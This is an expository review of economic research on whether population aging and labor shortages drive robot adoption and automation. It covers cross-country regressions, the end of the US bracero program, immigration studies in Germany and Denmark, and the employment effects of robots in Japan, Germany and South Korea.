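Acemoglu and Restrepo used yearly robot installations in 19 industries in 58 countries to test their prediction that aging increases robot adoption most in industries that rely on middle-aged workers and have tasks that robots can do. In chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on middle-aged workers, a 10-point increase in aging was associated with 0.25 more installations a year per 1,000 workers. In textiles, which rely on them much less, the increase was 0.05. The effect was also larger, by 0.2 installations, in industries where robots can replace many tasks, such as metal products, than in industries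 where they can replace few, such as agriculture.

These patterns remain when each country has its own constant, which limits the comparison to industries within the same country. A country's general enthusiasm for technology therefore can't explain them.

The link with middle-aged workers is the more fragile of the two patterns. For 24 countries, Acemoglu and Restrepo could divide robot installations by each industry's actual employment. When they used birth rates as the instrument and included a constant for each country, this link was no longer distinguishable from zero. The estimate was either 0.17, with a standard error of 0.19, or almost exactly zero, depending on how they measured the ease of automation. The link with ease of automation stayed strong, but it is the less distinctive of the two predictions, because anything that encourages a country to buy robots, such as a subsidy or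 a strong union, should have the most effect in industries where robots work well.

In the same 24 countries between 1995 and 2007, 10 points more aging was associated with a 16% larger gain in output per worker in the industries easiest to automate than in those hardest to automate. For all industries together, aging had no clear effect on productivity.

The theory also implies that anything else that draws people away from production work should encourage robot adoption. Rising education does so in the OECD, though it explains less of the variation than aging does. Rising employment among women doesn't, even though women are less likely than men to hold production jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this potentially puzzling and suggest that women's employment may respond to the growth of service jobs, which could go along with a smaller manufacturing sector and therefore fewer robots.

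### Population growth as a rival explanation

Abeliansky and Prettner, whose theory makes slow population growth the cause of automation, tested it on 60 countries between 1993 and 2013. They averaged the data over three-year periods and related the growth of robots per inhabitant to population growth in the previous period. Their preferred simple method, which compares each country with itself over time, gives a coefficient of −2.03. They describe this as a 2% reduction in the growth rate of robot density for a 1% increase in population growth. That 1% is a relative change in the population growth rate, not a one-percentage-point increase. They also had to transform the rates before taking logarithms, because negative numbers don't have logarithms. Both factors make the estimate hard to convert into a number of robots.

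The result depends on the method. Pooling all the observations without a constant for each country gave a coefficient of only −0.54, which was not statistically significant. Abeliansky and Prettner attribute this to countries differing in too many other ways. Three more complex methods that also compare each country with itself over time gave −1.7 to −1.8, and another gave −3.5. The link remained after controlling for income, openness to trade and secondary schooling. The journal version, *Automation and population growth* (Abeliansky and Prettner, 2023), also reports a reduction of about 2%.

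Abeliansky and Prettner count robots per inhabitant, so part of any link with population growth could come from more people sharing the same robots. This dilution alone would give a coefficient of −1, so they predicted one below −1. Their estimate of −2.03 has a standard error of 0.89, which makes it clearly different from zero but not from −1. Only one of their seven methods gave an estimate clearly below −1, at −3.5.

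Acemoglu and Restrepo included both aging and population change in the same regression and found that population change had no relationship with robots once aging was included. When they split the aging ratio into its two parts, robots increased as the middle-aged population fell and as the older population rose, by similar amounts. If a general lack of people were the cause, a larger older population should not increase robots. This favors age structure as the explanation for differences *between* countries over two decades. It doesn't directly contradict Abeliansky and Prettner, whose result comes from changes *within* countries over a few years.

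Rude repeated Abeliansky and Prettner's analysis using patents instead of robots, partly because the International Federation of Robotics' data are expensive and start only in 1993. The patents cover automation in general, not just industrial robots, and they measure invention rather than the use of machines in factories, so this is evidence about a related outcome. Slower population growth was again associated with more automation patents, but only in countries where most of the workforce was unskilled. South Korea and Germany don't fit this pattern well, because they have many robots and well-educated workforces.

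### South Korea and the question of timing

South Korea had 19.7 robots per 1,000 industrial workers in 2014, more than Germany or Japan. Yet its population was still growing by about 0.5% a year between 2010 and 2015, according to Abeliansky and Prettner. South Korea therefore seems to have adopted robots too early for a shrinking workforce to be the cause.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, however, the relevant measure of aging is the ratio of older to middle-aged people, and by that measure South Korea was aging faster than any other country in the sample. They also argue that firms plan ahead. A robot lasts about 12 years, so a manufacturer buying one in 2014 had reason to think about the supply of workers until 2026.

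The data are consistent with firms adopting robots in anticipation of aging. Aging between 1990 and 2015 and expected aging between 2015 and 2025 predict robot adoption equally well, while aging between 1950 and 1990 doesn't predict it. Firms have limited reason to plan so far ahead, since a robot bought in 1995 would have worn out long before 2025. But the main result barely changes when the regression includes only aging up to 2015, so it doesn't depend on such long-range planning.

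Rapid development could also explain the link between future aging and robots, because it could have caused both. South Korea's birth rate, for example, collapsed during the same decades in which the country built up its export industries. Future aging would then predict robots even if no firm acted on population forecasts. Using past birth rates as the instrument doesn't solve this problem, because they fell as part of the same development. The controls for income and schooling help. When Acemoglu and Restrepo also control for the number of robots in 1993 and the size of the manufacturing sector, β falls from 0.73 to 0.59, so initial industrial strength may account for part of the link but not most of it.

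With so few countries, one extreme case can also strongly influence the result. Acemoglu and Restrepo tried several ways of limiting the influence of South Korea and other outliers. Some made the estimate smaller, but it stayed statistically significant in every case.

South Korea has continued to age quickly, but its yearly installations of industrial robots have stayed at around 31,000 since 2019, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The country may already have automated most of the tasks that robots do well. The federation expects installations to grow in 2027 because of new investment by the car industry, not a change in the supply of workers.

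### Cars, exports and savings

In their slides, Acemoglu and Restrepo note that the industries with the most robots, such as car manufacturing, tend to be in aging countries. Germany, for example, may have many robots because it makes many cars. They respond that aging also goes with more robots within the same industry. But their 58-country regression divides each industry's robots by the country's *average* employment per industry, so a country with an unusually large car industry would still appear to use robots intensively. The 24-country regression is a better test because it uses each industry's actual employment. Its estimate of the effect of aging is about half as large, but still more than four standard errors from zero. A country's mix of industries may therefore explain some of the link, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

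A single industry can dominate the figures for a year. In Brazil, carmakers installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. The federation thinks investment by Chinese car companies was the most likely reason.

Export orientation is harder to rule out as an explanation. A manufacturer that competes abroad can't easily pass on higher wages to its customers, so it has a strong reason to automate whatever the age of its workforce. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for the size of manufacturing but not for dependence on exports in their main regressions. The American comparison helps because it controls for local industries and for competition from Chinese imports.

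In their slides, Acemoglu and Restrepo also argue against the explanation that saving for retirement creates the link by making machines cheaper. They point out that savings cross borders and that cheap capital should encourage investment in general, whereas the link with aging appears only for particular kinds of machines. Strong unions also predict more robots, which fits the theory because unions raise wages, but aging matters independently of unions.

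*The diffusion of industrial robots in Europe* (Nuccio, Guerzoni and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a region's mix of industries or its country better explains its use of robots. It covers 137 regions of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom after the 2008 financial crisis. Country explained a good part of the variation, so something national matters beyond the local mix of industries. The study doesn't test aging directly, and the national factor could be aging, but also wage bargaining, taxes or industrial policy.

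### China and the years since 2014

Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot data end in 2014, and Abeliansky and Prettner's end in 2013. Given how long robots last, nearly all robots now in use are newer than the ones in these studies. The largest change since then has been in China, which installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total.

Whether China fits the pattern depends on the measure. The studies count robots per worker or per inhabitant, and China has a very large workforce. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), Chinese factories have about 2 million robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan. Together with the federation's robot densities for 2024, these figures imply about 120 million manufacturing employees in China and 10 million in Japan. Relative to these workforces, China isn't an outlier.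 In 2025 it installed about 2.9 robots per 1,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 3.6 in Japan, even after a sharp fall there.

China looked like an exception to the link between aging and robot adoption until the International Federation of Robotics updated its figures for Chinese employment. The federation's *China overtakes USA in robot density* ranked China ahead of the United States on 2021 data, but the updated figures put China well behind. Someone testing the link with the older figures could have concluded that China had far more robots per worker than its demographics would predict, when the count of workers was wrong.

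The speed of the increase is harder to attribute to aging. Chinese carmakers installed 38% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, and the metal and machinery industry installed 44% more, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). A country's age structure changes much more slowly. Jane Heffner, the federation's president, credits the national robotics strategy that China began ten years ago. The federation also expects demographic change and labor shortages to keep demand growing. As a trade association, it has an interest in governments supporting robots, but industrial policy is a plausible explanation for much of the recent surge. China's strategy can't explain Acemoglu and Restrepo's earlier findings, because it began after their data end.

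The effects of aging are also hard to separate from those of policy, since a government may subsidize robots because it expects a labor shortage. Comparing Chinese provinces that aged at different speeds under the same national strategy would help.

Robot use can grow quickly in a young country. India's population is young, yet the International Federation of Robotics reports that its robot installations grew by an average of 27% a year between 2020 and 2025. The total is still small, at almost 10,500 robots in 2025. This growth is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, in which younger countries can adopt machines that older ones developed, but India's own age structure can't be driving it.

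## Sudden changes in labor supply and labor cost

Comparisons across countries cannot fully separate aging from the other changes that come with it, such as rising incomes and new industries. When a government suddenly adds or removes a large group of workers, fewer other things change at the same time, so it is easier to tell how employers respond to the change in labor supply.

Economists usually study such events with a method called *difference-in-differences*. They compare places that the event affected strongly with places that it affected weakly, before and after it happened:

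*outcome in place i and year t = a(i) + b(t) + γ × exposure(i) × after(t) + error*

The terms *a(i)* and *b(t)* are again constants, here for each place and each year. *Exposure* is the share of its workers that the place gained or lost, *after* is 0 before the event and 1 afterward, and *γ* is the effect. If farm wages rise by 10% in states that lost their foreign workers and by 8% in states that never had any, the estimated effect is 2 percentage points. The method assumes that wages would have risen equally in both groups without the event, which is more believable if they rose equally in the years before it.

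### The end of the bracero program

From 1942 to 1964, agreements between the United States and Mexico let Mexican workers, known as *braceros*, take seasonal jobs in the United States. The program grew to supply almost half a million workers a year to American farms, usually for six weeks to six months. In 1962 the Kennedy administration sharply raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the program on December 31, 1964. The main aim was to improve pay and employment for American farm workers.

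*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) tested whether ending the bracero program worked. The study used government archives to find the braceros' share of seasonal farm labor in each state in 1955, then compared highly exposed states with those that had fewer braceros or none. The share was above 20% in Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas. According to an earlier version of the study, highly exposed states lost about a third of their hired seasonal workers.

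In a state where braceros were 30% of seasonal workers, the researchers' model predicts that farm wages would rise by about 12% if farmers made no adjustments, and by about 3% if farmers could buy more of their usual equipment but not change their methods or crops. Both predictions are inconsistent with the data. Wages rose no faster in highly exposed states than elsewhere, and farmers there did not hire more American seasonal workers.

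Tomato growers in California relied on braceros more than anyone else. Harvesters that roughly doubled output per worker had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought them before the bracero program ended, when adoption jumped immediately. There was no such jump in Ohio, where the change in policy did not affect the supply of workers. Clemens and colleagues found similar but only suggestive evidence for cotton harvesting and for preparing sugar beet fields.

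In their model, machines can spread without a rise in wages. Suppose a region has 100 tomato fields, and harvesting a field takes four workers by hand or two with a machine. With 300 workers, farmers harvest 50 fields by hand and 50 by machine. If 60 workers leave, the remaining 240 can still harvest every field if farmers use machines on 80 of them. The wage stays at the level where both methods are equally profitable. If it rose, every farmer would switch to machines, which would require only 200 workers, and the 40 people without work would push the wage back down. Wages would rise only if the region had fewer than 200 workers. Employers may therefore have had a reason to automate even where wages did not change.

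Most other crops that depended on braceros, such as asparagus, lettuce and strawberries, had no comparable machine, and most of their growers responded to the loss of workers by producing less. Clemens and colleagues examined six of these crops and found large, lasting falls in the production of five, relative to less exposed states. Tomato and cotton production fell only slightly and briefly.

Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarizes older estimates for individual crops. Production of winter melons fell by 23% and total employment by 22%, so output per worker hardly changed. Wages rose by 67%, which is possible in the model when a crop has no machine. These are secondhand figures for one crop, so they deserve less weight than the comparison of states. Pickling cucumbers were also hard to mechanize when the workers left, and Michigan growers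 planted fewer of them in 1965 and 1966. Planting expanded again in 1967 as growers began using more mechanical harvesters.

Mechanization does not seem to have ended the bracero program by removing farmers' need for braceros and their reason to lobby for them. Congressional support for the program fell sharply in 1963, but only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros. Nor do farmers seem to have replaced braceros with unauthorized workers. Border apprehensions did not rise much in the years immediately after the program ended, and border enforcement did not weaken.

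### The response of inventors

In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2023) examined whether the loss of braceros also led to new inventions. San compared 16 crops, whose share of foreign seasonal labor in 1964 ranged from 2% for tobacco to 55% for lettuce. San searched the text of American harvesting and mowing patents for the names of these crops and found 2,563 patents from 1948 to 1985.

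After the program ended, a crop had 3.3% more patents per year for each additional percentage point of foreign labor in 1964. The average crop had about 4.1 patents per year before the program ended, so 10 points more foreign labor would raise this to about 5.6. When San weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, the effect fell to 2.3% per point, which suggests that the additional inventions were somewhat less influential than average.

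The effect reached its full size within three or four years and lasted for at least 15. San infers that some machines were nearly ready in 1964, because the effect started quickly, and that labor scarcity also led people to invent new ones, because the effect lasted so long. Patenting for the least exposed crops barely changed, so inventors do not seem to have simply shifted their efforts away from those crops.

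San found no sign that patents for crops that used many braceros were already increasing faster before 1965, as they might have been if those crops were about to mechanize anyway. Using distance from Mexico and the size of the local Mexican population in 1940 as instruments gave a larger effect, 4.5% per point. The effect was strongest for harvesting, the work braceros mostly did, at about 3.1%. The effects for cultivating (0.9%) and working the soil (−0.5%) were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

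The new machines did not make up for farm owners' losses. Farmland values fell permanently in the more exposed counties, relative to less exposed ones in states that had used braceros. A labor shortage can therefore speed up automation and still leave employers worse off.

San also concludes that if AI replaces workers, labor becomes more plentiful and wages may fall, which reduces the reward for developing more AI. This might limit AI's growth, but only while AI and people cost about the same.

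### Immigration and automation in factories

Farms in the 1960s were very different from modern factories, but studies of immigration provide more recent evidence. These studies mostly examine increases in the number of workers, so applying them to aging requires assuming that a decrease has the opposite effect.

Lewis (2011), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity*, compared American metropolitan areas in the 1980s and 1990s. Immigrants tend to settle where earlier immigrants live, so a national wave of immigration increased the supply of less-skilled workers much more in some cities than in others. In the cities with larger increases, plants making equipment and fabricated metal products adopted significantly less automation machinery per unit of output. The machinery replaced the least-skilled workers but made middle-skilled workers more useful. A city that loses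 mainly skilled machinists might therefore have less reason to buy such machinery.

Immigrants can choose where to live, which weakens comparisons between cities. If they go to cities with many manual jobs, the comparison partly reflects the kinds of factories there. *Labor supply and automation innovation* (Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler, 2024) avoids much of this problem by studying a German policy that assigned immigrants to regions. About 2.5 million ethnic Germans moved to Germany from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 2006, and most took low-skilled jobs. From 1996, most West German states distributed new arrivals according to quotas based mainly on population, area and tax revenue. Those who left their assigned region within three years lost their welfare benefits.

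The study covers 127 West German regions from 1991 to 2006. While the policy was in place, the number of ethnic Germans who arrived in a region averaged 12.4% of its low-skilled workforce and ranged from 1% to 25%. Danzer and colleagues used a machine-learning program to identify automation patents from their text. They estimate that a 10% increase in low-skilled workers reduced automation's share of all patents, which averaged 27%, by about 3.3 percentage points. That is about 2.5 fewer automation patents a year in an average region. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 6.2 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The number of other patents hardly changed, which suggests that the new arrivals did not affect innovation mainly by adding customers.

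The effect peaked in the fourth year and then faded, unlike the lasting increase in harvesting patents. One possible reason is that fewer ethnic Germans arrived each year.

Danzer and colleagues found that most of the effect came from large manufacturers, and that it was clearer for patents on production methods than for patents on products. They conclude that firms were mainly automating their own factories. Small manufacturers held few automation patents to begin with, so the difference between large and small firms is smaller in relative terms. A 10% increase in workers reduced automation's share by about 22% of its starting level at large firms and 16% at small ones, though the estimate for small firms is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

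The researchers also report that the effect appeared only in tight labor markets, where workers were hard to find, but the difference between these regions and the others is not statistically significant, so the finding adds little support for the idea that scarcity drives automation. The notes to their tables also define a tight market as one with above-median unemployment, which normally indicates the opposite. If the notes are correct, the effect appeared in regions where workers were easier to find.

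*Automation and Low-Skill Labor* (Mann and Pozzoli, 2022) measured robot purchases, rather than patented inventions, at about 3,000 Danish firms with more than 50 employees from 1995 to 2019. Between 1986 and 1998, Denmark assigned refugees to municipalities without regard to their skills or the local economy, and later immigrants often settled near people from the same country. The study therefore used where each nationality lived in 1993 to predict later immigration to each municipality. It found that a one-percentage-point increase in non-Western immigrants' share of workers made a firm 7% less likely to adopt robots.

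The robot data come from customs records, which miss robots that firms bought from Danish distributors. The records also include a broad category of other machines, though a narrower definition gave similar results. The journal version, *Robots and Immigration* (2024), also reports that robots most easily replace low-skilled immigrants of prime working age. This is consistent with the theory that aging encourages robot adoption by reducing the number of middle-aged production workers.

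The Danish study also shows how a local effect can be hard to see in national figures. The share of Danish workers who were non-Western immigrants rose from about 1.5% in 1995 to almost 8% in 2019. If the 7% effect applied to each additional percentage point, immigration would have reduced robot adoption by more than a third. Yet the share of firms using robots increased from 6% to 20%. That increase is somewhat exaggerated because the records miss robots imported before 1995, but other causes clearly outweighed immigration. The supply of workers can therefore influence which towns get robots first without determining the national trend.

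### Do wages have to rise?

In Denmark, immigration lowered the wages of low-skilled workers, which made robots less attractive, in line with the theory of directed technological change. In Germany, Danzer and colleagues found that immigration had no systematic effect on wages, probably because collective agreements covered most workers. Employers instead hired more low-skilled people, and unemployment grew. As Danzer and colleagues acknowledge, their study therefore does not directly test the theory that labor supply affects automation through wages.

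The German result suggests that the availability of workers can affect automation even when pay is rigid, because a machine is worth less to a factory once immigrants have filled its vacancies. This supports the argument that fixed pay need not prevent automation in nursing homes. But the German manufacturers had technology that could do the work and large budgets for developing more of it, and a nursing home may have neither.

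An increase in workers has not always reduced the use of machinery. *People and Machines* (Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, 2019) used immigration to American counties between 1860 and 1930 to estimate how capital affected the value of manufacturing workers with different skills. At first, machinery and other capital raised the value of low-skilled workers more than that of high-skilled workers, but this reversed around 1890. Doran and Yoon, cited by Danzer and colleagues, found that mass immigration of low-skilled workers in the early 20th century increased the overall rate of American innovation. Whether a labor shortage encourages a technology depends on whether the technology mainly replaces the scarce workers or needs them to operate it. Results for harvesters and robots therefore cannot predict how employers would use AI tools that help people work.

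### Labor costs in South Korean shops

Workers can also become more expensive without becoming scarcer, for example when a government raises the minimum wage. South Korea raised its minimum wage by 16.4% in 2018 and by another 10.9% in 2019. Shops and restaurants often pay low wages, so such increases give their owners a strong reason to use self-service machines. Any resulting automation is due to policy, not aging.

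The effects of labor supply and labor cost are hard to separate in South Korea's unstaffed shops, which include ramen restaurants, florists, pet supply stores and clothing boutiques. The number of these shops probably quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, according to the payments company Samsung Card in a Reuters report that the South China Morning Post published in July 2026. Owners generally cite both wages and hiring, but Kim Dongjin, chief executive of Lounge X, which runs cafés with the robot arm Baris, gave a demographic explanation: "The population of baristas in their early twenties is drastically declining."

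This explanation is plausible because birth rates were low about two decades ago. But the quadrupling also followed the large minimum-wage increases and overlapped with the pandemic, when customers had reason to avoid contact with staff. Reuters interviewed owners who had chosen to automate, so their answers are little evidence about owners who closed or kept human staff. Even Lounge X has people making the drinks in four of its 12 coffee shops.

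Hiring data could help distinguish the effect of a higher minimum wage on automation from the effect of aging. If the government sets the minimum wage above the market rate, more people apply for each job, so a café owner pays more but can easily find a barista. If young people are scarce, the owner has to offer more than the minimum and may still have vacancies. When owners report both high labor costs and trouble hiring, both may be contributing. Aging can also raise wages, so an owner who mentions only wages may still be responding to aging.

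A stronger test would compare businesses in the same town before and after January 2018, separating those with employees who earned less than the new minimum wage from those that already paid more. Both groups hired from the same aging population, so aging should have affected them about equally. If the lower-paying businesses installed ordering kiosks faster after that date, the minimum wage would be the likely reason. Without such a comparison, the spread of unstaffed shops is consistent with an effect of aging but is not good evidence of one.

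Most of these shops stay open 24 hours a day, including hours when a cashier might cost more than the shop earns, so some of the machines may not replace anyone. The shops also rely on customers' honesty, so low rates of petty crime make them cheaper to run in South Korea than in a country where owners would lose more stock to theft.

### From sudden shocks to slow aging

The studies of farms and factories give good reason to think that employers use more machines when manual workers are scarce and suitable machines exist. They are less useful for predicting how much automation aging will cause, because aging differs in several ways from the sudden shocks they examined.

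Braceros stayed in the United States for only part of the year, so when they left, farms lost many workers but few customers. Immigrants who settle permanently, as the ethnic Germans did, add both workers and customers. Aging is more like the bracero case, since people still buy food after they retire. But aging also removes the engineers, managers and skilled machinists whom factories need to install and run new equipment. Studies of low-skilled immigration may therefore overstate how much automation would follow when skilled and low-skilled workers retire together. None of the studies covers a sudden shortage of office workers, so they provide little evidence about AI software.

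A government can admit more foreign workers, for factories or care work, to offset some of the labor scarcity that aging causes. The German and Danish results suggest that this would slow automation of the jobs those workers take. How much immigration a country allows depends partly on whether its public prefers immigrants or robots, so two countries that age equally fast could automate at different speeds.

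Timing may matter most. Asparagus growers in 1965 had only the machines already on sale, but employers can see a shortage caused by aging decades ahead. Equipment makers therefore have time to develop new machines, which could make the response to aging larger than the response to a sudden shock. Employers also have time to move production to a younger country, which could make the response smaller. A carmaker planning a factory in 2026 already knows roughly how many 20-year-olds its home country will have in 2044, and can order more robots or build the factory elsewhere.

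## Jobs and wages after robots arrived in Japan, Germany and South Korea

Studies of Japan, Germany and South Korea show little or no loss of total employment after robots arrived, but in Germany and South Korea robots seem to have reduced the number of openings in factories. These findings only partly support the idea that employers in aging countries use robots to fill jobs they cannot find workers for, without displacing anyone.

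Nobody counts robots town by town, so most of these studies predict a region's robots from its industries:

*new robots per 1,000 workers in region r = sum over industries of (industry's share of r's workers × new robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationwide)*

German car plants added more than 100 robots per 1,000 workers between 1994 and 2014. A town with a fifth of its workers in car making therefore has a predicted increase of at least 20 robots per 1,000 workers. Researchers often use robot adoption in the same industries abroad as an instrument, to keep domestic booms and slumps from distorting the result.

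This method measures the effects of robots that factories bought because the technology had become better or cheaper, and it largely leaves out robots bought because of a local labor shortage. When a robot fills a welding job that has been vacant for a year, no worker loses that job, so the estimates may overstate the harm from robots bought because of shortages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the method to American regions in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced employment by about 1.7%, and earnings fell for workers at every skill level. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito cite these results alongside their own for Japan in *Robots and Employment* (2022). The American effect may not be permanent, since *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs* (Chung and Lee, 2023) found that between 2005 and 2016 robots at first replaced local jobs but later added to them, mainly because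 of the car industry. Some of the contrast between the United States and aging countries may therefore come from the years each study covers.

### Japan: more people in work, for shorter hours

Adachi and colleagues used Japanese robot makers' records of what they sold from 1978 to 2017, to which industries and at what price. Welding robots became cheaper much faster than assembly robots. In 1982 welding robots made up 46% of robot spending by makers of transport equipment but only 3% by makers of electrical machinery, so the price of robots fell faster for carmakers than for electronics firms. The study compares 13 industries over eight five-year periods:

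*log employment in industry i and period t = a(i) + b(t) + β × log robot price + controls + error*

A 1% fall in the price of robots led industries to use 1.54% more robots and employ 0.44% more people. These estimates control for the shares of workers under 35 and over 50, which should remove much of the direct influence of aging.

Adachi and colleagues think employment grew because lower production costs let firms cut prices and sell more. For each 1% fall in robot prices, output rose by 0.62% and product prices fell by 0.26%. The result for product prices holds only when the analysis excludes electrical machinery, whose prices were falling sharply for other reasons.

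The size of the employment gain is doubtful. Robots improved greatly over four decades, and when Adachi and colleagues adjust robot prices for quality, the employment gain from a 1% fall in price shrinks from 0.44% to between 0.02% and 0.04%. Without the last five years of data, the main estimate halves and is no longer distinguishable from zero.

Adachi and colleagues also compared local areas over 15-year periods. One more robot per 1,000 workers raised the number of people employed by 1.9% and hourly wages by 4.0%, but cut average hours by 1.9%. Total hours worked therefore hardly changed. They interpret this as work-sharing, though a shift toward part-time jobs would produce the same averages.

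The population of these areas also grew, by 1.8%, and the share of residents with jobs did not clearly change. Areas with more robots attracted people or kept those who would have left, partly at the expense of other areas. In a country with a shrinking population, robots may have more effect on which towns keep their workers than on how many people work nationally.

### Germany: fewer factory jobs, more service jobs

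Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used social security records from 402 German local areas between 1994 and 2014 and found that robots had almost no effect on total employment. For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.3% to a gain of 0.4%, which rules out a loss as large as the one estimated in the United States.

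Total employment was stable, but each robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs outside manufacturing. These two figures are less certain than the total. Areas with similar industries tend to have similar ups and downs, and when Dauth and colleagues account for this, neither figure is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The table shows the effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers. The estimates for the United States and Japan come from Adachi and colleagues, and those for Germany come from Dauth and colleagues. An asterisk marks estimates that are not distinguishable from zero.

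| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment | −1.7% | +1.9% | +0.1%* |
| Manufacturing employment | | +5.9% | −0.5%* |
| Other employment | | +0.8%* | +0.7%* |
| Employed share of the population, in percentage points | −0.39 | +0.12* | +0.01* |
| Average wage | lower | +4.0% (hourly) | −0.04%* (daily) |

Most of the additional German jobs were in services to other businesses, such as cleaning, security and IT. Hotels, restaurants and hairdressers gained few. Dauth and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shift may be outsourcing. If a car plant contracts out its cleaning, the statistics show a lost factory job and a new service job, even if the same person still does the work.

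*Industrial robots and information and communication technology*, a study of EU regions from 2001 to 2016, also found that robots reduced local employment in manufacturing and increased it in other sectors, with only a weak effect on total employment.

### South Korea: fewer factory vacancies

South Korean factories automated much faster than German ones. From 2010 to 2019, the number of robots per 1,000 workers rose by about 190 in South Korea's car industry and 178 in its electronics industry. Kim (2024), in *The impact of robots on labor demand*, compared job advertisements across South Korean cities in those years, using robot adoption in Singapore as the instrument. Robots did not reduce the total number of vacancies, but one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered vacancy growth by 2.6 percentage points in manufacturing and 2.5 points in routine jobs. Service vacancies did not clearly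 rise to offset this.

The average city gained about four robots per 1,000 workers, which implies about 11 percentage points less growth in manufacturing vacancies. These vacancies fell by 44% over the period, so robots might account for a quarter of the decline.

Vacancies are an awkward measure of whether robots fill empty posts, because an advertisement disappears when a robot takes over the work, whether nobody or 50 people had applied. Kim would need the number of applicants to tell these cases apart.

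Wage data also leave it unclear whether robots displaced workers or filled vacant jobs. A 2021 Bank of Korea report estimated that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers employment by 0.1 percentage points and real wage growth by 0.3 points, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Robots Bring Profit — and Unease — to South Korea’s Shaky Labour Market*. Displacement could explain the slower wage growth, but filling vacant jobs with robots also slows it, because employers no longer have to outbid others for scarce workers.

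Evidence on individual firms suggests more strongly that robots replace workers. Among South Korean companies with at least 300 employees, employment growth was on average 4.2% lower in those that introduced robots, according to Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*. The companies that introduced robots may also have differed from the others in other ways. A labor shortage is a less likely reason for their slower growth, because large firms usually find it easier to recruit.

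### Retirement and other explanations

Aging could explain why total employment held up. When many workers retire each year, a factory can cut jobs without dismissing anyone. A direct test would compare areas where many workers are close to retirement with areas where few are. Dauth and colleagues control for the share of workers aged 50 or over, but their main analysis does not make this comparison. Retirement cannot explain some of the evidence for the other explanations.

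One explanation is that robots made goods cheaper and so increased sales. This would explain why Japanese industries with cheaper robots produced more and hired more people, which retirement does not. The growth there seems to have come from domestic sales, which rose by 0.83% for each 1% fall in robot prices. Cheaper robots had no clear effect on exports. Exports may matter more in Germany, where the gain in service jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry, a large exporter, but Dauth and colleagues did not test the role of exports directly.

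German firms also kept their existing workers. The researchers followed about 720,000 manufacturing workers who were aged 22 to 44 in 1994. Over 20 years, workers in industries at the 75th percentile of robot adoption spent 171 more days with their original employer than similar workers in industries at the 25th. Nobody in the group was older than 64 at the end, so normal retirement played little part. German unemployment was also high for much of the period, so it is unlikely that most of the robots filled jobs that nobody wanted.

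Many of the workers who stayed changed jobs within the plant. In the regional data, workers who changed occupations account for about three quarters of the additional staff plants kept. Their new occupations tended to pay better and involve less routine work.

Labor institutions may have encouraged employers to keep workers. In many German firms, employees elect a works council, which has a say in decisions such as layoffs. Dauth and colleagues could not measure the councils' strength directly, so they compared areas with high and low union membership. Plants in high-membership areas kept twice as many additional workers, and the loss of manufacturing jobs there was a third as large. Both differences are within the margin of error, and the areas may have differed in other ways, including the age of their workers.

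In Japan, large manufacturers have traditionally offered long-term employment, pay that rises with seniority, and rotation between jobs. Their unions each represent a whole company rather than one occupation, so a welder who moves to another department stays in the same union. Adachi and colleagues argue that these practices made workers more willing to accept robots. Japan's robot boom began in the 1980s, when its population was still fairly young, so aging is a poor explanation for that acceptance. The direct evidence is thin, consisting mainly of press reports from the time and 2021 interviews with three robot makers, who have an interest in saying that nobody lost a job to robots.

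A company history of Kawasaki Heavy Industries, which Adachi and colleagues quote, describes an early robot line that took over the work of 20 experienced welders on two shifts. The robots replaced people rather than filling vacancies, but according to this history the welders were glad to leave hard, dirty and dangerous work. Whether automation hurts workers in such a case depends on whether the company has other work for them.

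### Who lost jobs and pay

In Germany, people who entered the labor market after 1994 account for 53% of the loss of factory jobs. People who already worked in manufacturing account for only 17%, because many who would have moved to another factory stayed where they were. The remaining 30% is mostly people who would otherwise have entered manufacturing from unemployment or another sector.

Manufacturers hired fewer young Germans, a loss that does not appear as layoffs. But most of these young people did not end up without work. The estimated increase in young people starting service jobs was larger than the decrease in those starting manufacturing jobs. In areas with more robots, more people under 30 had university degrees and fewer had completed apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think young people may even have benefited in the long run.

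The estimated loss for young people was smaller in areas with strong unions than in areas with weak ones. This is some evidence that the protection of existing staff does not explain the lack of openings, though these estimates are also imprecise.

Hiring fewer young people should also make factory workforces older, so robots may be partly a cause of aging workforces as well as a response to them. Dauth and colleagues found a small increase in the average age of manufacturing workers, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

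In Japan, by contrast, employment of people under 35 rose with robot adoption, and their hourly wages rose by 5.0% for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, more than those of any other group in the study. Employment of people aged 50 or over showed no clear gain when local areas were compared, but it showed the largest gain when industries were compared, so the evidence does not show that any age group lost out.

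Average earnings in Germany barely changed. But machine operators in heavily automated industries lost a total of about 41% of one year's pay over 20 years, or roughly 2% a year, compared with operators in industries with few new robots. Managers and engineers may have gained slightly. University graduates seem to have done better than other workers, but the estimates by education are imprecise, so the pattern is less clear than it is for occupation. Workers who had to leave their original employer generally earned less afterward.

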